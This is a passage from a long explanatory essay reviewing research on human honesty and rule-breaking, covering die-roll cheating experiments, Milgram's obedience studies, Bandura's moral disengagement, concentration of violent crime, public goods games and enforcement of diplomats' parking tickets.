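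Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also tried tripling the payments, giving another student any money the participant did not claim, and making it impossible to find out who had reported which number. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect, but the groups compared had about 80 to 140 people each, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Experience made a clearer difference. Among 111 people who took part twice, 52% reported a four or a five the first time and 77% did the second time.

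So many of these students falsely claimed a five that psychopathy can't explain it. Taking a few francs from a research budget is a small wrong, and apparently many people who would never steal from a till will do it.

### Do people lie this little everywhere?

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. They scaled the results so that 0 is the average payment if everyone tells the truth and 1 is the payment if everyone claims the maximum, which for the Zurich die would be 2.50 francs and 5 francs. The average score was 0.234, equivalent to about 3.09 francs, so people gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

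We would get this score if just under a quarter of people always claimed the maximum and the rest were honest, or if nearly everyone exaggerated a little. We therefore can't tell from the score how many people lied.

Larger stakes made little difference. An extra dollar of possible gain changed the score by less than 0.01, and not in a consistent direction. *Incentives and cheating* also found no more lying at higher stakes in a die-roll game that paid participants between $1 and $50 for reporting a five. But $50 is a small sum to most participants in rich countries, so these results are weak evidence of what people would do if they could safely steal a year's salary.

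Abeler and colleagues then ran their own experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why so many tell the truth. In one, people drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. When the researchers raised the share of winning draws from 10% to 60%, the share of losers who claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points. The lie was worth the same in both cases, but a claim to have won is more believable when most people win. People also lied less when a computer made the draw and the experimenters could check it afterwards. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

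A pooled average can hide large differences between experiments. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig's *The Truth About Lies* pooled 565 experiments that used four cheating tasks. The research-methods blog Data Colada objected that even studies in which people privately flip a coin differ too much to combine. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, Hertwig says that dishonesty is not just a characteristic of the individual and that researchers have to consider the temptations people face.

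The objection also applies to some extent to the figure of 0.234, which is better evidence that people seldom lie as much as they could than it is a measure of human honesty. (Journals have also retracted several papers on dishonesty since 2021 amid allegations of data fraud. That is a reason to rely on results that many laboratories have reproduced, and the basic die-roll result is one of them.)

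### Honesty and corruption in 23 countries

In *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, Gächter and Schulz gave the die task to 2,568 students in 23 countries, adjusting the payments to local prices. They compared the results with an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in each country. The index used data at least eight years old, so the students could not have contributed to the problems it measured.

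An honest group would have claimed an average of 2.5 units of money. Students in countries with fewer violations claimed an average of 3.17, and students in countries with more violations claimed 3.53. So students everywhere lied somewhat, but no group came close to the maximum of 5.

The estimated share of fully honest people ranged from 4.3% to 87% across countries, but perhaps half of the variance between countries is noise. Each country had only about 112 participants, and each estimate depends on multiplying a small number of reported sixes by six. If the true share had been the same everywhere, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points between countries, compared with the 21 observed.

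Countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud had fewer fully honest students, but not more students who claimed the maximum regardless of the true result. If this is right, a corrupt society mostly turns people who might otherwise have been honest into people who exaggerate a bit. However, a sample of 23 countries could easily miss a weak relationship. It also cannot show whether corruption makes people less honest or whether less honest people tolerate corruption, though Gächter and Schulz favour the view that institutions and values shape each other.

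### What makes people obey a pointless rule?

The traffic-light task described earlier tests a rule that has no purpose, unlike the rule against lying for money, which most people consider moral. Gächter and colleagues ran the task and its variants with 14,034 participants, most of them American online workers. About 55% to 70% waited for the green light at their own expense.

Habits learned on real roads do not seem to explain why people waited at the traffic light. When the researchers replaced the light with a grey area in which people had to wait until a cross disappeared, 59.7% obeyed. Of 103 students tested with the traffic light in a university laboratory, almost the same share, 60.2%, waited.

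Gächter and colleagues tested what changes this behaviour. They first gave the rule a purpose by setting aside a dollar for the Red Cross and cancelling the donation if the participant went through the red light. Obedience rose from 55% to 61%. They then added a 10% chance that a rule-breaker would lose all the money earned in the task, which made almost no difference. With a 90% chance, obedience rose to 78%.

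Becker's theory of punishment correctly predicts that a weak threat has little effect on obedience and a strong one has more. But it can't explain why more than half of the participants obeyed when there was no threat. About a fifth still broke the rule when they would almost certainly lose their money.

Other people's behaviour mattered too. In a second round, some participants saw circles on the screen that replayed the moves of earlier participants. Among those who saw nobody else, 77% waited at the red light. Seeing one rule-breaker in a group of at least two reduced this by about eight percentage points, and only 55% waited after watching six others all go through the light. Watching six people obey barely raised the rate above 77%. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) also found that seeing violations led to more violations.

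Abeler and colleagues got a different result for lying. They changed people's beliefs about how often others claimed the winning result by more than 20 percentage points, but this did not make people lie more. We would expect this from Bicchieri's distinction between social and moral norms if waiting at the light is a social norm and telling the truth is a moral one. But the results may also differ because Abeler's participants only read about what others might have done, while Gächter's watched what others did.

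### Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren

All these experiments compare groups. To find out whether people who are honest in one situation are also honest in others, researchers have to test the same people in different situations. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May did this on a large scale. Biola University's *Hugh Hartshorne* describes their project, which ran from 1924 to 1929 and led to three books.

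*Studies in Deceit* (1928) gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, the children marked their own work without knowing that the researchers had already recorded their answers. In another, they could steal a coin that came with a puzzle. Older children were, if anything, slightly less honest than younger ones.

A child who cheated in one test often behaved honestly in another. The correlations between different kinds of test were low, averaging about 0.2. If scores followed bell curves, a child who was more honest than average in one test would have had only a 56% chance of being more honest than average in the next. Hartshorne and May concluded that children's honesty is more a collection of habits, each tied to a particular kind of situation, than a general trait.

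Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley (1983), in *Behavioral development and construct validity*, set out the standard reply to findings of this kind, which is that any single measurement contains error and averaging many measurements removes much of it. Whether a girl copies an answer on one test depends partly on how honest she is, but also on whether she knew the answer and where the teacher was standing. If we add up her results on many tests, these other influences partly cancel out, so the total reflects her honesty better than any single test does.

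A formula shows how much this can matter. If any two tests correlate at *r*, then two separate sets of *k* tests should correlate at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If single tests correlate at 0.2 with each other, the total scores on two sets of ten tests correlate at 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71. A child who was more honest than average across the first ten tests would then have about a 75% chance of being more honest than average across the second ten.

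Hartshorne and May's low correlations still stand after the reply, and the same data support both sides, depending on whether we want to predict a single act or behavior over many years. Knowing who will mark tomorrow's spelling test helps a parent predict whether a boy will cheat in it. Character matters a good deal when an employer wants to predict how much a cashier will steal over ten years.

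Personality questionnaires also capture some of the stable differences in how people follow rules. One trait they measure is Honesty-Humility, which includes sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed. According to *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018), earlier research had established that people who score higher on this trait cheat less in experiments, but had not measured precisely how much less.

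### Milgram's obedience experiments

The most famous evidence for the power of situations comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who began his experiments at Yale University in 1961. He told each participant to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and going up to 450. The other person was an actor who received no shocks. In the first version Milgram published, 26 of 40 participants (65%) continued to 450 volts.

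Following the rule in the traffic-light task costs participants a little money and harms nobody. Milgram's participants, however, had to choose between the experimenter's instructions and the constraint against hurting people, so the people most inclined to follow rules may have done the most harm.

Milgram then changed one thing at a time. When the victim was in the same room, 40% of participants went to the end. When the experimenter left and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did. When two people posing as fellow participants refused to continue, 4 of 40 (10%) went to the end. The participants in these versions came from the same area and answered similar advertisements, so differences in character can hardly explain the fall from 65% in the first version to 10%. But even in the first version, 14 of the 40 participants refused to go to the end, though they faced the same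 pressure as the 26 who obeyed.

For ethical reasons, later researchers have mostly stopped Milgram's experiment at 150 volts, when the victim first demands to be let out in his best-known version with spoken protests. Jerry Burger reported in 2009 that 70% of his American participants were prepared to go on past this point, while 82.5% had gone on in Milgram's comparable version. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) found that 72 of 80 participants pressed all ten switches they were asked to press. So people still obey in the early stages, but these studies can't show how many would reach 450 volts.

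The psychologist Diana Baumrind criticised Milgram in 1964 for deceiving his participants and causing them severe distress. Gina Perry later studied his archive and found that the experimenter often pressed people harder than the official script allowed, and that many participants doubted that the shocks were real. Those who fully believed they were real were more likely to stop.

The 65% figure may therefore overstate how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. Comparisons between versions are more reliable, because most of these problems affected all of them. But some of the drop to 40% could have occurred because participants sitting next to a screaming man found it harder to believe he was acting.

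### Does cheating in the laboratory predict misconduct outside it?

Abeler and colleagues cite six studies in which behaviour in cheating tasks, such as reporting a die roll, correlated with cheating outside the laboratory. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang found that government nurses in India who reported suspiciously high dice rolls were more likely to be absent from work without good reason. Jan Potters and Jan Stoop deliberately overpaid some students after an experiment, then emailed to ask whether they had received the right amount. Those who had apparently cheated in the laboratory were less likely to admit the overpayment. In France, Zhixin Dai and colleagues found more cheating in the task among passengers who travelled without a ticket. Among Indian milkmen, cheating in the task was likewise associated with watering down milk.

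The link appears in such different settings, which is encouraging. But studies that find no link are harder to publish, so the published ones may exaggerate it.

However, a single roll is a very poor measure of one person's honesty, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Only about half of the Zurich students who reported a five had lied (18.3 out of every 35), so a researcher who treated them all as cheats would misjudge nearly half of them. Asking each person to report many rolls helps, for the same reason that averaging Hartshorne and May's tests does. Even then, these tasks are much better suited to comparing groups than to assessing individuals, such as job applicants.

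### Always, never and sometimes

People may divide into a few who nearly always follow the rules, a few who nearly always break them when they gain by it, and a large group whose conduct depends on temptation, what others do and the chance of being seen. The direct evidence on whether they do comes mainly from the versions of the traffic-light task in which Gächter and colleagues asked each person what they would do in several circumstances.

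| | If more people disapproved of breaking the rule | If more people followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always waited | 19% | 20% |
| Never waited | 29% | 34% |
| Waited once the number was high enough | 30% | 31% |
| No clear pattern | 22% | 15% |

About half of the participants changed their answer depending on the circumstances, which supports the idea of a large middle group. But a fifth always obeyed and about a third never did, though someone who ignores a pointless rule may still be a decent person.

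The sizes of the groups also depend on the situation. In the later experiment with the donation and the 90% chance of punishment, 57% of people always obeyed and only 6% never did. With neither, 26% always obeyed. So most of the people who "never" follow a pointless rule will follow it when breaking it costs them or someone else something.

Something similar happened in the Zurich die-rolling experiment. An estimated 42% of the students who came back for a second session would claim a five whatever they rolled, compared with 22% of first-timers. There is some sign of a stable honest group, though. The people who reported a low-paying number in the second session had reported high and low numbers about equally often in the first, as honest people would, but there were only 25 of them.

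The evidence is strongest for the large middle group, because researchers have changed its behaviour by varying one thing at a time. The idea that the same people are at the extremes in every situation has the weakest support. Most of these studies tested people on only one kind of rule, and Hartshorne and May, who tested many, found that following one kind was only weakly related to following another.

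## How do people with ordinary consciences justify breaking rules?

About half of the participants in the traffic-light experiments changed their answer depending on the circumstances, and few of them can have been psychopaths. When people with ordinary consciences break rules, they usually have some reason why it is all right this time. Psychologists call this moral disengagement, meaning the ways of thinking that let people do what they believe is wrong without blaming themselves.

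Suppose Elena maintains forty lifts. Every three months she has to test the emergency brake on each one and sign a safety record. One winter she falls behind and signs for twelve brakes she has not tested. She believes that falsifying safety records is wrong, she has never stolen anything, and she would never forgive herself if one of her lifts injured somebody.

### How self-blame works, and how it stops working

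The best-known explanation of such lapses comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*. Children at first behave well because other people reward and punish them. As they grow up, they adopt their own standards and feel satisfied or ashamed depending on whether they meet them. They also learn to anticipate these feelings. Normally Elena would imagine how she would feel after signing without testing the brake, and so she would test it.

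Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) argue in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* that a conscience, once formed, does not control everything a person does. People blame themselves only if they see an act as wrong, as their own doing, as harmful, and as harmful to someone who matters. Bandura lists eight ways people can fail to see one of these things.

Elena can change how she sees the act. She can find a moral justification, such as that patients need a hospital lift that a test would put out of service. She can use a euphemism, such as "catching up on the paperwork". (Bandura also mentions the passive voice, which leaves out the culprit, as in a report that some tests "were missed".) She can also make a flattering comparison with something worse, such as a rival company whose inspectors never visit the buildings.

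She can also hide her own part in it from herself. Elena displaces responsibility if she tells herself that her manager gave her more lifts than anyone could test, so the decision was really his. Milgram's experimenter encouraged this when he told participants that he took full responsibility. Real managers seldom say so, and often make sure they don't find out what their staff are doing. Responsibility becomes diffuse when several people each do a small part. If one person plans the visits, Elena signs, a clerk enters the records and an engineer approves the summary, none of them has to feel that they are endangering passengers.

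Elena can also play down the effects by telling herself that the brakes have passed every test for nine years, so one more test would make no difference. This is easier when the people who might suffer are out of sight. Bandura describes an arms dealer who avoided learning what his customers did with his weapons, because he could not have stayed in the business if he had thought about it.

The last two mechanisms concern the victims. Elena dehumanises the tenants of a run-down tower block if she comes to see them as animals who wreck every lift she repairs. She blames the victims if she decides that people who overload a lift and jam its doors will be entirely at fault when it falls.

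This happens gradually. Bandura describes a prison guard who strapped the prisoner's legs to the chair at executions. Early on, he thought about it when he got home. By the end of 126 executions, it was "just another job". Elena might begin by signing for a brake she tested five weeks ago, and only later sign for one she has not seen since the summer.

Moral disengagement also doesn't make people irresponsible in general. Bandura thinks the people most useful to a harmful scheme feel a strong duty to their superiors but no accountability for the effects of their own actions. Elena may be punctual, loyal and scrupulous about her expenses. She may even sign *because* she is conscientious, since her manager needs the records by Friday.

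### Measuring moral disengagement

Bandura and colleagues wrote a questionnaire with 32 statements, four for each of the eight mechanisms, and gave it to 799 pupils aged 10 to 15 near Rome. The pupils marked how far they agreed with excuses for fighting, lying, stealing and the like. Their answers did not separate statistically into the eight mechanisms, so the researchers added them all into one score. The score's reliability was decent (0.82), but the single factor accounted for only 16.2% of the variation in answers, so the individual statements evidently measure many other things too.

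Among the older pupils, the score correlated at 0.45 with self-reported delinquency. A child who admits to making excuses may also be more willing to admit to stealing, so other people's reports are a better test. The correlation with aggression was 0.36 when pupils rated themselves and somewhat lower, at 0.29, when either their classmates or their mothers rated them.

Some excuses correlated with delinquency more strongly than others: 0.42 for redescribing the act, 0.39 for disparaging the victim, 0.21 for misrepresenting the effects, and 0.19 for hiding one's own responsibility. Schoolchildren who steal seldom have a boss to blame, so displaced responsibility could still be important among adults.

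Later studies have mostly confirmed the link. *Moral Disengagement Among Children and Youth* (Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel, 2014) combined 27 samples with 17,776 participants aged 8 to 18 and found an average correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.32). That is about as strong as the link Gillespie and colleagues found between psychopathy and dangerousness. The correlation was stronger among adolescents than among children. It was also stronger when both measures came from the same kind of source, which suggests that some of it comes from how the traits were measured.

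Other meta-analyses give slightly higher figures. *Moral Disengagement as a Self-Regulatory Cognitive Process of Transgressions* lists one of 41 papers on aggression and another of 20 articles on crime, each with an average correlation of 0.35. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Disengagement and Cyberbullying* reports a correlation of 0.34 for online bullying across 38,425 participants, based entirely on correlational studies.

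The same link appears among adults at work. Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, found that employees who disengage more also commit more misconduct, even after allowing for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Abusive supervisors and office politics were associated with more disengagement, while ethical leaders and fair treatment were weakly associated with less. Luan, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, pooled data on 20,957 people and found that disengagement is also associated with wrongdoing on the employer's behalf. Elena's false signatures are partly of this kind, because the company gets paid for forty tests.

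### Do the excuses come before the act or after it?

Moral disengagement can happen before someone breaks a rule, or afterwards as a rationalisation, and *On the Effects of Ethical Climate(s) on Employees' Behavior* describes both. Elena, for example, may have thought of the hospital patients before she signed, or only that night, when she could not sleep. A correlation between moral disengagement and rule-breaking could arise either way. If the excuses come only afterwards, getting rid of them would make people feel worse without making them behave any better.

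The strongest evidence that excuses come before the act is experimental. In a 1975 study by Bandura and two colleagues, participants supervised a group of people solving problems and could punish poor performance with electric shocks of varying strength, though nobody actually received any. Some supervisors set the strength alone and others set it jointly. The researchers described the group in humane, neutral or animal-like terms. Supervisors punished more harshly when they shared responsibility, and more harshly still when they had also heard a dehumanising description. They held back when they alone were responsible and the description was humane. Another experiment, by Edward Diener and colleagues, found that people behaved more aggressively when the researchers gave an assault a harmless name.

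The experimenters decided who heard what, so the descriptions must have caused the difference in behaviour. It is less certain that they did so by switching off self-blame. Bandura and colleagues acknowledged in 1996 that this step was assumed but not measured in the earlier experiments. Their own survey could not confirm it, because it measured excuses and misconduct at about the same time. Their model fitted the data better than two alternatives, but neither alternative treated misconduct as the starting cause.

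Rationalisation also has experimental support. In 1958 the American psychologist Judson Mills asked schoolchildren how bad they thought cheating was, gave them a contest in which they could cheat, and then asked again. Those who cheated tended to become more lenient about cheating, and those who resisted the temptation tended to become stricter. The children chose for themselves whether to cheat, so this study was less well controlled than the shock experiment, but their opinions changed after the act.

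Studies that follow people over time differ on whether moral disengagement, or excusing one's own misconduct, leads to misconduct or follows from it. *Disengaging from Evil* surveyed adolescents a year apart. In an analysis that also included Machiavellianism, boys who reported more antisocial behaviour at the start went on to disengage more, but earlier disengagement did not predict later antisocial behaviour. *Withstanding Moral Disengagement* (Paciello, Fida and colleagues, 2022) surveyed workers three times and found that misconduct led to excuses, which led to further misconduct. This cycle was weaker among workers who felt able to look back critically at their own failures and to resist pressure. Among those confident of both, earlier misconduct did not predict later misconduct.

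Ogunfowora and colleagues found that people more prone to moral disengagement expect to feel less guilt before they do wrong, but report more guilt and shame afterwards. They may have more to feel guilty about. But if people made these excuses mainly to comfort themselves afterwards, the excuses would seem to work rather badly.

It seems most plausible that people make excuses after breaking a rule, and that those excuses then make it easier to break the rule again. If Elena invents an excuse in January to get to sleep, she can use it again in April before she signs, and it will presumably come more easily the second time.

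### Cheating a little and still feeling honest

Bandura's theory explains how people can do terrible things. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed a related theory of small dishonesty in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008). People want the money they could get by cheating, but they also want to think of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as they can while still seeing themselves that way. According to the theory, they cheat more when they can easily call it something other than cheating, and less when they are reminded of their moral standards.

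The best-known experiment tested the effect of attention. Students had a few minutes to search 20 grids of numbers for pairs that add up to ten. Beforehand, some wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and others wrote down ten books they had read at school. When the experimenters checked the answers, students had solved an average of about 3.1 grids. When students reported their own scores and nobody could check, those who had listed books claimed an average of 4.2, while those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.8, so the reminder apparently eliminated cheating.

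Recalling the Ten Commandments reduced cheating in the original experiment, but not in a replication that Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2018) organised with a plan fixed in advance. Nineteen laboratories, with 4,674 participants, met the criteria for the main analysis. In the original experiment, students who could cheat claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer grids after recalling the Commandments than after listing books. In the replication, they claimed 0.11 more, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.31, which rules out anything close to the original effect.

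A related claim also lacks good support. Mazar and Ariely co-wrote a 2012 paper which reported that people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in instead of afterwards. The result failed to replicate in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after evidence emerged that someone had fabricated data in one of its experiments. So there is little reason to think that a brief reminder of morality makes people noticeably more honest, or that a pledge printed at the top of Elena's safety record would help much.

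The idea that people cheat more when they can redescribe the act has better support. In another of the 2008 experiments, students solved 3.5 grids on average when the experimenters checked their scores. Students who reported their own scores claimed 6.2 when paid in cash and 9.4 when paid in tokens that they exchanged for cash moments later. The large replication did not test this result, so the evidence still comes only from the original laboratory.

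Shaul Shalvi and colleagues (2011) found independent evidence using a private die roll like the one in Zurich, except that a six paid the most. Everyone was supposed to report the first roll, but some people rolled only once while others rolled several times, supposedly to check the die. Those who rolled several times lied more, and their reports resembled those of people claiming the highest of three rolls. (The highest of three rolls is a six 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a single roll.) Apparently, claiming a six from a later roll feels less like lying than inventing one. The students in Zurich could also keep rolling, so some of them may have had the same excuse.

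People in many laboratory experiments also lie much less than they safely could, which supports the theory. But they may be protecting their reputation rather than their self-image. Abeler and colleagues found that people lie more when others are more likely to believe the lie, which self-image cannot explain. Shalvi's result is harder to explain by reputation, because nobody else saw any of the rolls and the extra rolls didn't make a reported six more believable.

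### A missing constraint and a bypassed one

If lack of concern is the right explanation of psychopathy, then a highly psychopathic inspector needs no excuse to sign a false record. He signs when it benefits him and he is unlikely to get caught. Elena has a working constraint and needs an excuse to get around it, so Bandura's account suggests that seeing the victims should stop her. A dramatic example comes from the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, where the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saw a terrified woman with a baby and a child clinging to her leg. He landed between the villagers and the American troops, and told his gunner to fire on the troops if they attacked. Meeting the people who ride in the lift ought to affect Elena much more than it affects her psychopathic colleague.

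In practice the two kinds of failure overlap, and many people probably have a weak constraint that is also easy to bypass. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Longitudinal Relationship Between Dark Triad Traits and Moral Disengagement in Adolescents*, surveyed 1,410 Chinese adolescents three times and found that Machiavellianism, followed by psychopathy, predicted later moral disengagement. This is surprising, because people with little conscience should have little need for excuses. They may be making the excuses to other people, or a questionnaire about excuses may partly measure indifference to harm.

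The difference still helps predict who will break rules and when. A callous employee's conduct depends on his own incentives, and his colleagues may well be honest. Elena can follow the rules for years, until she has an excuse that fits. She usually picks up an excuse like "catching up on the paperwork" from colleagues who have the same manager and the same backlog.

Fida, Skovgaard-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied shared excuses like these in *The suspension of morality in organisations*. In their largest study, they surveyed 3,050 workers in 113 organisations about how people there justify wrongdoing, for instance by saying that competitors do worse. Workers who saw more of these justifications were more likely to act unethically on the organisation's behalf and to keep quiet about wrongdoing they saw. The influence could run either way, because people who misbehave may like to believe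 that everyone around them does too. Decrop and McCart (2026) report in *It's Okay, Everyone Else Is Doing It* that moral disengagement and friends' delinquency declined together among 1,354 young offenders over seven years, but the direction of influence is uncertain there too.

Shared excuses weaken one of the most common safeguards, a second signature. Suppose Elena and a colleague must both sign each record, and each signs falsely one time in twenty for unrelated private reasons. Both sign falsely only one time in 400. Suppose instead that they are scrupulous except when the company is short of staff, which happens in one quarter out of twenty, and that everyone then agrees the tests can wait. Each still signs falsely one time in twenty, but they do it in the same quarter, so both signatures are false one time in twenty and the second adds no protection.

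## How do societies contain a rule-breaking minority, and when does that fail?

A society can manage without strong moral constraints in every member, as long as it can keep people with weak ones from doing much harm. Most lifts are safe even though some inspectors sign false records, and most shops make money even though some cashiers steal. Societies limit the harm through detection, sanctions and limits on power, which work best when a few people do most of the damage.

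### A few people commit much of the violence

In *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions*, Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013) counted the violent-crime convictions of nearly 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. By the end of 2004, 3.9% of them had at least one. The 1.0% with three or more accounted for 63.2% of all 234,383 convictions, and the 0.12% with eleven or more accounted for about 20%.

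Even if everyone in Sweden were equally violent, some people would get several convictions by chance. With about one conviction for every ten people, chance would give three or more convictions to roughly 350 people, but 24,342 people had that many. Violence in Sweden is therefore more like the chain of shops in which a fixed 1% of cashiers do all the stealing than the one in which everybody steals now and then.

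These persistent offenders are not the same group as the psychopaths discussed in earlier sections. Of the 2,812 people with eleven or more convictions, 60% had a hospital diagnosis of a substance use disorder and 22% had a hospital diagnosis of any personality disorder. Both figures are probably too low, because hospital records miss people who never went to hospital.

Because crime is concentrated in a small group of people, the police can contain it without watching everyone. Repeat convictions also help identify persistent offenders. The share of people who were convicted of another violent crime was 44% after a first violent conviction, 59% after a second, and about 90% after eleven.

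Stopping every violent offender after the third conviction would have prevented 32% of all violent convictions. Falk and colleagues put the figure at 53%, but that includes the first three convictions of people who had four or more. Stopping everyone after the first conviction would have prevented 60%, but it would have meant restraining 93,642 people permanently, 56% of whom never had another violent conviction.

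Conviction records may make violence look more concentrated than it is, because a man the local police know well is probably more likely to get caught the next time he offends. But long prison sentences kept some people with one or two convictions from being convicted again.

### How free riders wear down cooperation

People can damage a society without assaulting anyone. Taxes, clean streets and honest safety records depend on many people doing their share, and someone who does nothing benefits as much as the rest. Economists study this problem with the public goods game.

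Suppose four players each receive 20 tokens. They can keep them or put them in a common pot, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If everyone gives everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player ends up with 32. If nobody gives anything, each ends up with 20. But if one player keeps his 20 while the other three give all of theirs, he ends up with 44 and they end up with 24 each. Someone who benefits from other people's contributions without making his own is called a free rider.

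Most groups give a fair amount at first and then less each round. Many players are conditional cooperators, who are willing to give if others do. Suppose 30% of a large population give nothing and the other 70% give whatever the average was in the previous round. If the average starts at 10 tokens, the next is 7, because 70% of people give 10 and the rest give nothing. It then falls to 4.9, 3.4, 2.4 and 1.7, even though 70% of people never wanted to give less than their share.

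In this model, a smaller minority only slows the decline. If 1% give nothing, giving halves after 69 rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) found in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments* that real conditional cooperators speed the decline, because many of them want to give somewhat less than others do. If everyone gave 90% of the previous round's average, giving would fall to 59% of its starting level in five rounds, even with no outright free riders.

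A conditional cooperator in this game can respond to a free rider only by giving less. This also hurts the other cooperators, who then give less themselves.

### Punishing the selfish, and sometimes the generous

Suppose players can also spend one token to take three from somebody else. A free rider gains 12 tokens by keeping his 20 while the others give. If each of the three others spends two tokens on punishing him, he loses 18, which leaves him 6 tokens worse off than if he had given too.

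However, each of the three would do better if the other two paid for the punishment. If everyone were selfish, nobody would punish, and free riders would have nothing to fear. Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested this in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, the working paper for their 2000 article. Players punished free riders heavily, although it cost them money and brought them no material benefit. The further a player's contribution fell below the group's standard, the more he lost. Under this threat, contributions rose instead of collapsing.

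People punish offenders even in games they play only once, where punishment can't earn them better treatment next time. *Explaining Antisocial Punishment* reports that Fehr and Gächter concluded in 2002 that anger motivates this punishment. Anger helps deter free riders because they can't count on an angry person to hold back when punishing would only lose that person money.

The threat of punishment only has to change the behaviour of the 30% who would otherwise not contribute. Once they do, the average contribution stops falling, and conditional cooperators keep giving without any threat. The threat also works on some people with weak moral constraints, such as the Machiavellian players in Spitzer's experiment, who shared fairly when others could punish them.

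Punishment can also do harm, because people can use it against those who cooperate. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods experiments with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only those who gave little, while in others they punished those who gave a lot just as much, which sometimes cancelled out the benefit of punishment altogether. According to *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly learned to profit from cooperating. In Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, a substantial share of students paid to penalise people who were more generous than themselves, even though they benefited from that generosity.

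People who punish generous players may be free riders taking revenge on those they suspect of punishing them. They may also resent people who make everyone else look mean, or simply be spiteful. Herrmann and colleagues found more of this punishment in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of things like tax evasion, though sixteen groups are too few to show what causes what. Still, the experiments suggest that the power to punish is not always enough to contain free riders, because people also need to agree on who deserves punishment.

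### Containment without police

For most of history, people dealt with rule-breakers without police or prisons. In *Psychiatric labeling in cross-cultural perspective*, the anthropologist Murphy (1976) described a Yupik community on the Bering Sea that had a word, *kunlangeta*, for someone who knows what to do but does not do it. People applied it to a man who repeatedly lied, cheated and stole, stayed behind when the others went hunting and took advantage of the women, and ignored every reprimand. When Murphy asked what would have happened to such a man in the past, an informant replied that somebody would have pushed him off the ice when nobody was looking.

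The word distinguishes knowing a rule from following it, much as psychologists later did. The remark about the ice is weaker evidence because it is one person's account of what would probably have happened, not a record of a killing.

In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that many small foraging societies were egalitarian because their members acted together against anyone who tried to dominate them. They usually began with criticism and ridicule. If that failed, they might ignore the person's orders, avoid him, drive him out or, as a last resort, kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the group dominates the person who wants to dominate it.

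In a band of thirty people, everyone knows who shares meat and who steals it, and a man the band drives out may not survive. The band can also kill a bully, but because it acts on gossip and has no court to hear an appeal, it can also kill an innocent man whom his neighbours dislike.

These methods do not work well in a city, where a thief can rob strangers and still be a good neighbour. Andenaes (1966) argues in *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment* that informal pressure is enough to make most people follow the rules in a small community that changes slowly. This pressure weakens in a large and mobile society, which has to rely more on the law.

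The law also strengthens informal pressure. Andenaes lists three restraints on someone tempted to commit a crime: moral inhibitions, fear of what friends and colleagues would think, and fear of punishment. Friends and colleagues learn of the crime through the arrest and trial, so when the police stop working, people lose some of their fear of disgrace as well as their fear of prison.

### What happens when enforcement weakens?

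Until late 2002, New York City could ticket United Nations diplomats for illegal parking but could not make them pay. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) report that the diplomats accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets in about five years.

Diplomats' unpaid tickets varied widely by country. The Norwegian, Swedish, Canadian and Japanese missions had practically none, while Egypt's 24 diplomats averaged 141 each per year. The ten worst missions had about 5% of the diplomats and more than a third of the tickets. After adjusting for the size of the mission, Fisman and Miguel found that a drop in home-country corruption from Nigeria's level to Norway's was associated with about 80% fewer violations. But the pattern has large exceptions. Kuwait had the worst record, at 249 tickets per diplomat per year, although surveys rated it less corrupt than average.

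Many of the diplomats evidently had some reason besides fear of punishment not to park illegally, since otherwise we would expect nearly all of them to have parked wherever they liked. But when the city gained the power to take away the diplomatic plates of cars with several unpaid tickets, violations fell by about 98%. So enforcement had an even larger effect than the differences between countries.

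Diplomats also collected more parking tickets the longer they stayed in New York, and the increase was larger among those from less corrupt countries. Their moral constraint may have weakened as they watched colleagues park illegally and get away with it. Or they may have obeyed at first because they did not know how safe it was to disobey, and parked illegally once they learned. The tickets are consistent with both explanations.

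Occupied Denmark provides a test with crimes more serious than unpaid parking tickets. According to the National Museum of Denmark, the Germans dissolved the Danish police on 19 September 1944 because they saw the force as a potential military threat. For the rest of the occupation, the country had only an improvised, unarmed watch corps, which was of little use unless it caught someone in the act.

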